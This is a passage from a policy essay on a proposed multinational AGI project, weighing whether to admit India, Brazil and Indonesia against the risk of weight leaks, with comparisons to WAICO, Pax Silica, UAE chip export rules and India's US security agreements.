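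The states most capable of stealing the weights are also not the candidates for admission. Giving Brazil a stake in the project wouldn't make China want the weights less, though it might make Brazil quicker to expel Chinese officers who used its territory against the project. MacAskill's invitation to China would do more to reduce the motive for theft, if China accepted it. But even close partners steal from each other. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, sold American secrets to Israel until his arrest in 1985, while Israel was receiving billions of dollars a year in American aid.

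The invented leak rates used earlier show how much deterrence admission would have to bring. If nine founders each had a 2% chance of leaking, adding three newcomers that could only use the model, at 0.5% each, would leave the total risk unchanged if their joining cut each founder's risk to about 1.84%. If the newcomers had full access and a 2% risk each, the founders' risk would have to fall to about 1.34%. If they had full access and a 10% risk each, no cut would be enough, because the chance that at least one of the three leaked would be 27%, more than the founders' original total of 16.6%. Admission could therefore plausibly offset the risk it adds only if the newcomers had little access.

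### WAICO as a rival attraction

Adan's remaining argument is the threat of rival coalitions. In 2023 she pointed to an AI study group within BRICS, and China has since founded WAICO. At WAICO's launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence lent the body some standing, although China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system.

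Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He offered AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the SCO and BRICS, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. He said that one country shouldn't develop AI as a solo performance, which is an obvious criticism to make of a project in which the US held 52% of the votes.

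The offer is small, since each country would get only about 28 training places a year even if WAICO's 36 named signatories other than China were the only ones sharing them. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, and that China said it would concentrate on practical partnerships and capacity building. The public accounts mention no plan to build a frontier model together, so WAICO competes with the project for influence over rules and standards, not as a developer.

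Its appeal may still grow. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes Xi's bet that states that can't afford the best American models, and don't want to follow rules made by others, may find a Shanghai-based body attractive. She thinks the offer is better than most of China's earlier ones but won't be convinced until a broader range of countries joins. She also sees a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its open models. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions reports that Beijing may restrict access to those models, which would weaken the offer.

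There was no joint project to join in July 2026, so the evidence on whether admission would have changed any country's choice is indirect. Of India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the UAE, none is known to have joined both WAICO, the Chinese body, and Pax Silica, the American pact on AI supply chains. An American offer may therefore keep countries out of WAICO, but India had its own reasons to avoid a Chinese organisation, including the border clash of 2020. Among the ASEAN states, Indonesia and Malaysia signed at the start, while Singapore and the Philippines didn't. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the split to different development needs and technology partnerships, and finds no clear division into camps.

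WAICO doesn't seem to bar members from joining rival groups either. China has invited the US to join, as well as the European Commission, which had already signed Pax Silica for the EU, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az. Brazil would probably have signed in Shanghai even with a seat in a US-led project, since it gave up nothing by signing. But a seat might have changed how much money and talent Brazil later put into Chinese programmes. The three candidates together produce about 7% of the world's economic output, so their full support would help China but wouldn't decide a race.

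Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's design, is a precedent. It started in 1964 with an American share of about 60%, and India, Brazil and Indonesia all joined. The Soviet Union stayed outside and in 1971 founded a competitor, Intersputnik, with eight other socialist states, but Intersputnik remained much smaller. Letting developing countries buy in probably helped Intelsat keep them, but Intelsat also had the better network. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, so the project couldn't count on the same advantage.

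Tehran Times reported that Iran asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models at WAICO's first summit. If other members want the same, the project could compete with WAICO better by offering the right to buy frontier chips than by offering a vote. MacAskill's terms reserve that right for members, which gives candidates a reason to join apart from gaining a say in the project.

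### Surveys and UN votes

No known survey has asked whether people would accept a joint AGI project, or whether they would accept it more readily if their own government took part. The nearest evidence is the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 37% of people trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU and 27% for China. In India 89% trusted their own government to do so, and in Indonesia 74%. Indians might therefore think better of a project that their government helped to run. But people who trust their government to regulate AI may not want it to help build AGI.

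Forethought uses a different survey to argue against governance by all countries. Across 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strongman or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part in a multilateral project. This gives some reason to worry about widening the membership, but respondents were judging how to run their own country, so their answers don't show how an Indian governor would vote on giving one person control of the project.

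UN votes are little help in judging whose leadership the candidates prefer. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one resolution on AI led by the US and another led by China, both without a vote and with almost no objections.

### Whether a seat would mean anything

Critics could call the seats tokenism, since latecomers' votes matter only when the founders disagree. In that case, though, their influence would be real. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares and one of them voted no, the other founders would have about 65% of the vote, about a point and a half short of two-thirds, and would have to win over somebody else. India could then ask for something in return for its vote.

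The legitimacy gained also depends on when these countries join. MacAskill wants a small group to settle the terms before others join, and the choice of developer and of the AI's basic aims might come soon afterwards. A country that joined later would be accepting decisions it had no part in. However, his treaty is only interim. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and a candidate that had joined would take part. Intelsat's members also renegotiated their first agreement, and the American share fell below 40% in 1973. But the US had good commercial reasons to keep the other members in, and its reasons might be much weaker once it had AGI.

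Three large states also can't speak for the rest of the developing world. With all three inside, two-thirds of humanity would still be outside, including all of Africa. Neighbours may resent the choice. Pakistan has long opposed a permanent seat for India on the UN Security Council, and Argentina and Mexico have opposed one for Brazil. A project of twelve states would fall nearly as far short of Guterres's standard of a seat for every nation as one of nine. But MacAskill's rules allow any government to join if it pays and keeps the rules, so the three would be early members under a rule open to all. The project could defend that more easily than picking three representatives.

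A leak that ended in catastrophe would also destroy the project's legitimacy, because no amount of consultation would make up for the result. The size of this effect depends on how many leaks are catastrophic. Suppose the project scores 50 out of 100 for legitimacy without the three newcomers, and zero after a catastrophe. If each newcomer had full access and a 10% chance of leaking, and one leak in ten were catastrophic, admission would have to raise the score by only 1.2 points to compensate. If every leak were catastrophic, it would have to raise the score by about 19 points, or by less than one if the newcomers could only use the model. The scores, like the leak rates, are invented. The loss L already includes the direct damage from a catastrophe, so this side of the test should count only the loss of legitimacy.

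Candidate governments may not want the seat. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a place on the board requires more than 1% of the project's investment. On a $1 trillion project that would be over $10 billion, about eight times the roughly $1.25 billion India approved in 2024 for five years of its AI programme. A joining government would also have to promise not to build its own frontier model and defend that promise at home. Brazil sent Esther Dweck to the WAICO signing, and Brasil de Fato reports that she is the minister responsible for public-service management and innovation. This is weak evidence that Brazil's government is thinking about better public services more than about AGI.

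If India or Brazil declined a fair offer, the project would still gain some normative legitimacy because the founders would have given them a real choice, and it would have shared no secrets. It would gain much less if the price or timing made refusal certain. The draft treaty allows contributions in kind, so the founders could lower the price by accepting land, electricity or researchers' time. However, Indian researchers working on the project would know some of its secrets.

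## Membership terms that give a say without giving access

Membership covers several separate rights, which the project could grant one at a time. An Indian governor on the project's board, for example, would never need to see the secrets that an Indian engineer on its staff would learn. The project could give candidate states a vote, equity and use of the models, which probably bring most of the legitimacy gained by admitting them, and withhold research and weights until it had reason to trust a member with them. The United States has already given India and the United Arab Emirates partial terms of this sort, though neither got a share in running an AI project.

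### Eight rights and what they expose

The table ranks eight rights from least to most revealing and shows which ones Forethought's draft gives to each grade of country. The ranking is an inference from how each right works, and no known published proposal contains one.

| Right | What it exposes | Founders | Later members | Non-members in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Accounts and spending plans | 52% for the US, 15% for the other eight | Up to 23%, which companies may also buy | A share of 10% |
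| Vote | Board papers, timetables, test results | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Use of the model | Answers, which a thief can use to train an imitation | Yes | Yes | Cheap but restricted |
| Safety audit | A model's weaknesses and dangerous abilities | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sight of research | Written methods and results | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff posts | Methods, including failures nobody wrote down | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
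| Hosting of computers | Weights in use, and training code | Yes | No | No |
| Custody of weights | The whole model, or almost nothing if divided | One encrypted part | No | No |

Custody comes last in the table because a member with a complete copy of the weights could lose the whole model, though dividing the encrypted weights would remove most of that danger. Hosting is nearly as risky because running a model normally requires decrypting its weights within reach of the host government. A safety audit could go almost anywhere in the table, depending on what access the auditors need. Auditors who only question a finished model learn little more than its paying users do, but those looking for abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal may need to examine the weights or retrain a copy.

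The draft does not cover audits, access to research or staff posts, the three main ways research secrets would leak. Intelsat is a poor model on these points, because its members had wide rights to the technical information that its contractors produced. If the AGI project copied that rule, every later member could ask for the training methods.

Some rights are easier to withdraw than others. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US made Anthropic cut foreign nationals off from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The project could suspend a member's use of a model just as fast, but it couldn't take back what an engineer had learned, so staff posts need stricter conditions. The same episode gives candidate states a reason to doubt any offer limited to using the model.

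India's vote may matter less than it seems. The draft lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members get and non-members in good standing don't, which suggests that non-members' shares carry no vote. If only a few countries had joined, about 90 of every 100 shares would then vote. Assuming the eight smaller founders held equal shares, the US and any five of them would have about 61, just over two-thirds of the voting shares. No major decision could pass without the US, so if six founders also had to agree, any decision they supported would already have enough votes without India's. If non-members' shares also voted, the founders would sometimes need India's vote.

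The project could give later members a say without disclosing anything more to them. For example, it could require half of them to agree before it released a model's weights. China, which the draft also invites to join, might then try to organise a blocking group, so the project would probably want to limit the rule to a few decisions.

To be in good standing under the draft, a country must observe the limit on training runs and must not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Taking the status away counts as a major decision, so the US couldn't cut off Indonesia's share of the 10% by itself. The draft doesn't specify who would decide that a state was behind an attack. Attributing an attack often takes investigators months and usually rests on evidence that governments won't publish.

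### The UAE and American chips

The UAE belongs to BRICS alongside China and Russia, yet it hosts large numbers of advanced American chips. It has no vote on what American companies build with them. MacAskill proposes the reverse for later members, who would have a vote but no computers on their soil.

G42 is an AI group in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In 2023 American officials objected to its Chinese equipment and investments. G42 gave up its Huawei hardware and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* (2026). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat.

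Microsoft and G42 also signed an assurance agreement they had worked out in consultation with both governments. It covered physical and computer security, compliance with American export rules and checks on customers. Reuters reported that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaches and enforce them through arbitration in London. The main inspector was therefore a company that had just invested $1.5 billion in G42 and wanted it to succeed. Washington couldn't enforce the contract directly, but it controlled the export licences for the chips.

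The US government granted those licences in batches. Microsoft said in November 2025 that earlier licences had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and that new ones covered the equivalent of 60,400 more. That month the US Commerce Department also allowed G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

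In July 2026 the department largely replaced individual licences with a list of approved buyers. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the UAE's government agencies and armed forces, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American firms buy the most advanced chips without a licence. The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is on the list. State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify automatically. Other firms can apply, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The department keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

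G42 and Core42 must also become US companies by 6 April 2027, when their approval lapses, or apply to keep it. The rule doesn't define a US company. American export control experts said they had never seen such language and didn't know how the firms could comply, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Becoming one might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares, which G42 has reportedly discussed. The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to keep the status without restructuring G42. She told EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) that the grey area would last as long as Washington saw commercial interest and no evidence of risk.

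G42 seems to have kept the promises it made in 2024. There is no public evidence that chips or models sent to it since then have reached China, though no independent inspector has published a report. The most serious allegation predates those promises. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that, according to American intelligence from 2022, G42 had supplied Huawei with technology that helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 denied it. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that after the July rule Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed what he called inaccurate commentary, and that the company said the new status would strengthen AI security.

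A diverted chip would also help China less than it once did, because Washington now allows China to buy powerful chips. In 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received permission to buy more than 400,000, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. This doesn't apply to model weights and research methods, which no government sells.

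The July rule didn't rest on security alone. Alongside the UAE's export controls, the Federal Register text cites the country's investments in the US and its help during the American war against Iran, a BRICS member. According to CoinGape, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon also holds 49% of a firm connected to World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The rule gives the Emirati armed forces access with no expiry date and doesn't itself set any condition about Chinese equipment. The missing condition is odd because the UAE suspended talks on buying F-35s in 2021 partly over American demands about Huawei's place in its networks.

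The war also showed that computing facilities are vulnerable to military attack. In March 2026 strikes hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE, and in September the company said it couldn't restore data held in only one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM. A joint project that placed computers in a member state would have to consider both whether the buildings could survive an attack and whether the host might copy what was inside.

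The list of approved users and the automatic expiry date are the useful parts of the UAE terms for the project. They put the burden on the company seeking the chips, which must show its record again at a fixed time. The demand to become a US company is a bad model because nobody has defined that condition, so an inspector can't check it.

### India's access to American military secrets

India gained access to American military information over eighteen years, one category at a time. The 2002 General Security of Military Information Agreement obliges each government to protect the other's classified military information about as strictly as the owner does, and not to pass it to a third country without consent. It mainly covered government bodies and state-owned manufacturers. In December 2019, an industrial security annex let American companies share classified information with private Indian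 ones.

Two other agreements gave India access to particular American systems. The Communications Compatibility and Security Agreement (COMCASA) of September 2018 gave India encrypted American radios and data links. Until then, India's American-made patrol and transport aircraft had used commercial substitutes. The Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement of October 2020 covers maps and satellite data, which can help missiles and drones find their targets.

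None of the four agreements required India to leave the SCO or stop buying Russian arms, and India signed its S-400 contract a month after COMCASA. Their conditions applied to the shared information and equipment. American rules require holders of such encryption devices to account for each one and accept inspections. The 2002 agreement lets each country's security officials visit the other's facilities, and in 2009 India also accepted American checks on how it used the weapons it had bought. Indian opposition politicians called those checks a humiliation, and the government answered that inspectors would come only at a time and place India had agreed to. Inspections on those terms will show whether a missile is missing, but are less likely to show who has examined it.

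There is no known published case of India passing protected American information to Russia or China. In the best-known betrayal between India and the US, Rabinder Singh, an officer in India's foreign intelligence service, fled to the US in 2004 after allegedly spying for the CIA. The US has kept widening the range of information it shares with India, which suggests that American officials were broadly satisfied. American intelligence reportedly helped Indian troops repel a Chinese advance on the disputed India-China border in December 2022.

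The agreements are encouraging evidence about India, but that evidence has two limits. American officials can withhold a document whenever they have doubts, whereas a project member with a standing right to see research would get new material without that check. The agreements also work best for things an inspector can count, such as encrypted radios. An inspection can't show whether an official has described a training method to a Russian colleague.

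### What India promised in Pax Silica

Pax Silica asked much less of India. India signed on 20 February 2026, during an international AI summit in New Delhi, and became the coalition's twelfth member, according to CircleID's *AI*. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, in the copy on the Lithuanian government's website, commits signatories to very little. They say they understand the importance of cooperating as they enforce their "respective policies" on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue access, influence or control, so India still writes the rules it enforces. They will also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology, and they seek to build trusted networks and data centres.

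NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a sharper version, in which the signatories coordinate their enforcement and the undue access comes from "countries or entities of concern", a phrase that American officials apply to China and Russia. It is somewhat unclear which of the two wordings India accepted. The milder one would be easier to reconcile with India's membership in the SCO, which also includes China and Russia.

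Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes the declaration as an expression of serious intent. The declaration has no inspectors, deadlines or procedure for expelling a member, so nobody could formally say that India had broken it.

India went further on 15 November 2026, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the US, the UAE and seven other Pax Silica participants. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines sensitive technologies to include software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Stolen model weights and training methods would almost certainly fit. The signatories call protecting these technologies a "shared endeavor" and plan working groups, including one on the security and resilience of superintelligence.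 According to a footnote, some participants use that word to mean AI in general.

India signed the San Francisco Declaration eleven weeks after the SCO's Bishkek summit and nine weeks after it hosted the BRICS leaders, which suggests that neither grouping stopped it from agreeing in principle to protect AI secrets alongside Washington. The declaration doesn't name China, although the headline summary in Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* (2026) presents competition with China as one of its purposes. It is too early to tell whether the working groups will produce rules that anyone can check.

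Pax Silica has also developed something like grades of membership. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 35 countries had signed a loose statement on expanding access to AI and 25 had signed the main declaration. Only ten signed in San Francisco, at a retreat for "founders". They include India and the UAE, which are BRICS members, but not Germany or Canada, which are on MacAskill's list of founders. Other participants may sign later, so the absences may mean little.

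Neither Brazil nor Indonesia is known to have joined by late 2026. Neither was among the nine parties that signed up in June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (2026) counted Singapore and the Philippines as the only Southeast Asian signatories that September. Indonesia has preferred a bilateral deal, and in February 2026 it signed a trade agreement with the US that includes provisions on critical minerals, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026). Brazil has kept more distance, and by late August it hadn't answered two American proposals on critical minerals, according to The Star's *US critical minerals proposals to Brazil go unanswered as China looms* (2026). So the US has tested partial terms on India and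 the UAE, but there is hardly any record to judge for Brazil and Indonesia.

### Voting on research a government hasn't read

The main weakness of giving members a say without access is that a vote is of little use to a government that can't judge what it is voting on. If the project asked Brazil to approve a new model and showed it only a press release, Brazil would have to trust the Americans or vote no.

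The weakness affects only some decisions. Ordinary documents would be enough for a government to judge most of the nine kinds of major decision in Forethought's draft, such as whom to exclude, how to amend the treaty and what principles the AI should follow. Enforcement decisions may depend on intelligence reports. Technical evidence matters most when the project chooses a company to build the AI, deploys a model or releases its weights. Even then, the voter mostly needs to know what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, and seldom needs to know how engineers trained it.

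Since the 1960s, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group has let allies without nuclear weapons, such as Germany and the Netherlands, discuss when and how the alliance might use them, without the US sharing its warhead designs. The comparison is imperfect because a defence minister can debate strategy without knowing how a warhead works, while the safety of an AI model may depend on a technical detail that only a specialist would notice.

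A secure reading room is the simplest way to show a government more. Officials read the project's documents in a guarded room, without phones or copies. German members of parliament used one from February 2016 to read draft texts of the proposed EU-US trade agreement. They had two hours at a time and could take handwritten notes, but they couldn't discuss the contents in public or bring in experts. Many complained that they couldn't make sense of the legal English in the time allowed. In May 2016, Greenpeace published 248 pages of the texts. It never said who had supplied them, and many people outside the reading rooms also had copies. A reading room limits how much visitors can carry away, but it doesn't help those who lack the expertise to understand the material.

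Cleared national experts could supply that expertise. Britain tried this with Huawei, which supplied equipment to British telephone companies. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where British staff with security clearances examined its source code. A board led by Britain's cyber security agency published its findings each year, without the code. In 2018 and 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment, and both Huawei's critics and its customers took the finding seriously. A member state could send specialists to the project's site on the same basis. They would read the safety evidence, run their own tests under supervision and report to their government without describing the methods.

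Suppose the project wanted to release a model's weights, and three Brazilian experts had spent a month reviewing the evidence. The Brazilian government might receive a ten-page summary of what the model could do, including the experts' opinion that the tests for help with biological weapons were too easy. The Brazilian governor could then vote no, or ask for harder tests, without having seen any training code. If we assume, for illustration, one leak per thousand people with access, the three experts would add about 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a leak, much less than giving a whole ministry access would.

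If the project's own staff wrote the summary, a member couldn't be sure that they hadn't removed an awkward finding on security grounds. It would be better if the national experts drafted it and the project deleted only technical details, with a panel from several member states settling disputes. The experts would also become obvious targets. Their own government might press them to reveal more than the rules allowed, and a foreign intelligence service would know which three people to approach.

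The project could answer some of its members' questions without showing anyone the evidence. From 2007, Britain and Norway studied how a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another was dismantling a warhead. Norway couldn't lawfully learn the design, so the two built a detector with an information barrier, which measured the object's radiation and displayed only a red or a green light. They tested it on a harmless radioactive substitute. An AI project could similarly run agreed tests on the weights inside its own site and report only whether the model had passed. Members could examine the test program beforehand, but the tests would cover only what members had thought to check, and a new model's most worrying abilities might not be included.

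Whatever the method, a government would struggle to explain its vote at home. An Indian minister who rejected a model on secret evidence couldn't tell parliament why, so the vote would do less to win acceptance for the project in India than one the minister could defend in public. The project could reduce the problem by publishing the summaries after a delay, since most of its secrets become less valuable within a few years.

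### Whether grades repeat old hierarchies

Graded membership is familiar to countries that have spent decades in the lower grades, and James Görgen, the policy specialist who wrote the CircleID essay, objects to Pax Silica on these grounds. He argues that developing countries sign declarations about AI for everyone while a restricted club aligned with Washington manages access to the tools. He points out that the State Department has offered members a "concierge service", in which American diplomats help them obtain advanced chips. A joint AGI project with founders, later members and states in good standing would be open to the same complaint, and the founders in MacAskill's proposal would get data centres and parts of the weights without passing any test.

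Supporters of tiered membership can reply that a member's tier needn't be permanent. If the project published its conditions for each right and applied them to every member, including founders, India could earn the same rights as Germany, and Germany could lose them. No published author is known to make this argument about a joint AGI project. The table gives illustrative conditions based on the cases above and RAND's security levels.

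| Right | Condition | How the project would check |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | No unapproved large training runs, no cyberattacks on members | Data centre monitoring and usage logs |
| Vote, with a reading room | A secure room and a short list of named readers | Unannounced inspections |
| Sight of research and staff posts | A binding secrecy agreement, criminal penalties, prompt reports of breaches, common vetting rules | Officials from another member repeat a sample of the vetting |
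| Hosting of computers | No Chinese or Russian equipment on the site, protection at SL4 or above, a law against state seizure of the machines | Trial attacks by outside specialists |

Several founders might not meet the membership conditions. Germany would have to show how it controls former intelligence officials who take private work, which its government can't currently measure. The United States would probably fail the condition on seizure unless Congress changed the law, because the government has broad emergency powers over private industry. Yet MacAskill wants half of the project's computing to be in the US. If the project had no choice but to waive the condition for the US, that would give Görgen a good example, though the kill switches might partly make up for the waiver.

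How members decide on promotion matters as much as the conditions for it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so China alone has been able to keep India out since 2016, regardless of India's export controls. The American rule on the UAE leaves the decision to three officials in one government, who may count help in a war as a qualification. A joint project could instead treat a favourable inspection report as final unless two-thirds of the votes rejected it, much as MacAskill's draft does with applications to join. Each approval could also lapse after two or three years, as G42's will in 2027, so that no member kept its grade because of an old inspection.

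Equal conditions would still be harder for some countries to meet than for others. Brazil would have to repair a weak civil registry before its vetting could match Canada's, and Indonesia has less experience of running isolated networks. The project could pay for inspections, secure rooms and training for a tiny fraction of the cost of a large training run. But funding can't quickly fill gaps in personal records, so a country might meet every other condition and still wait years to meet the vetting standard.

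The harder problem is time, since India took eighteen years to get from its first American information agreement to the one on satellite data. If AGI arrives within a decade, a candidate that started with a vote and gained access at that speed would still be outside the laboratory when the important decisions were made. The project could shorten the wait by judging people and buildings individually, without first reaching a verdict on a whole government. An institute in Bengaluru could meet the conditions within a year or two, and an Indian engineer who moved to the central site could meet them sooner, provided the project did the vetting itself.
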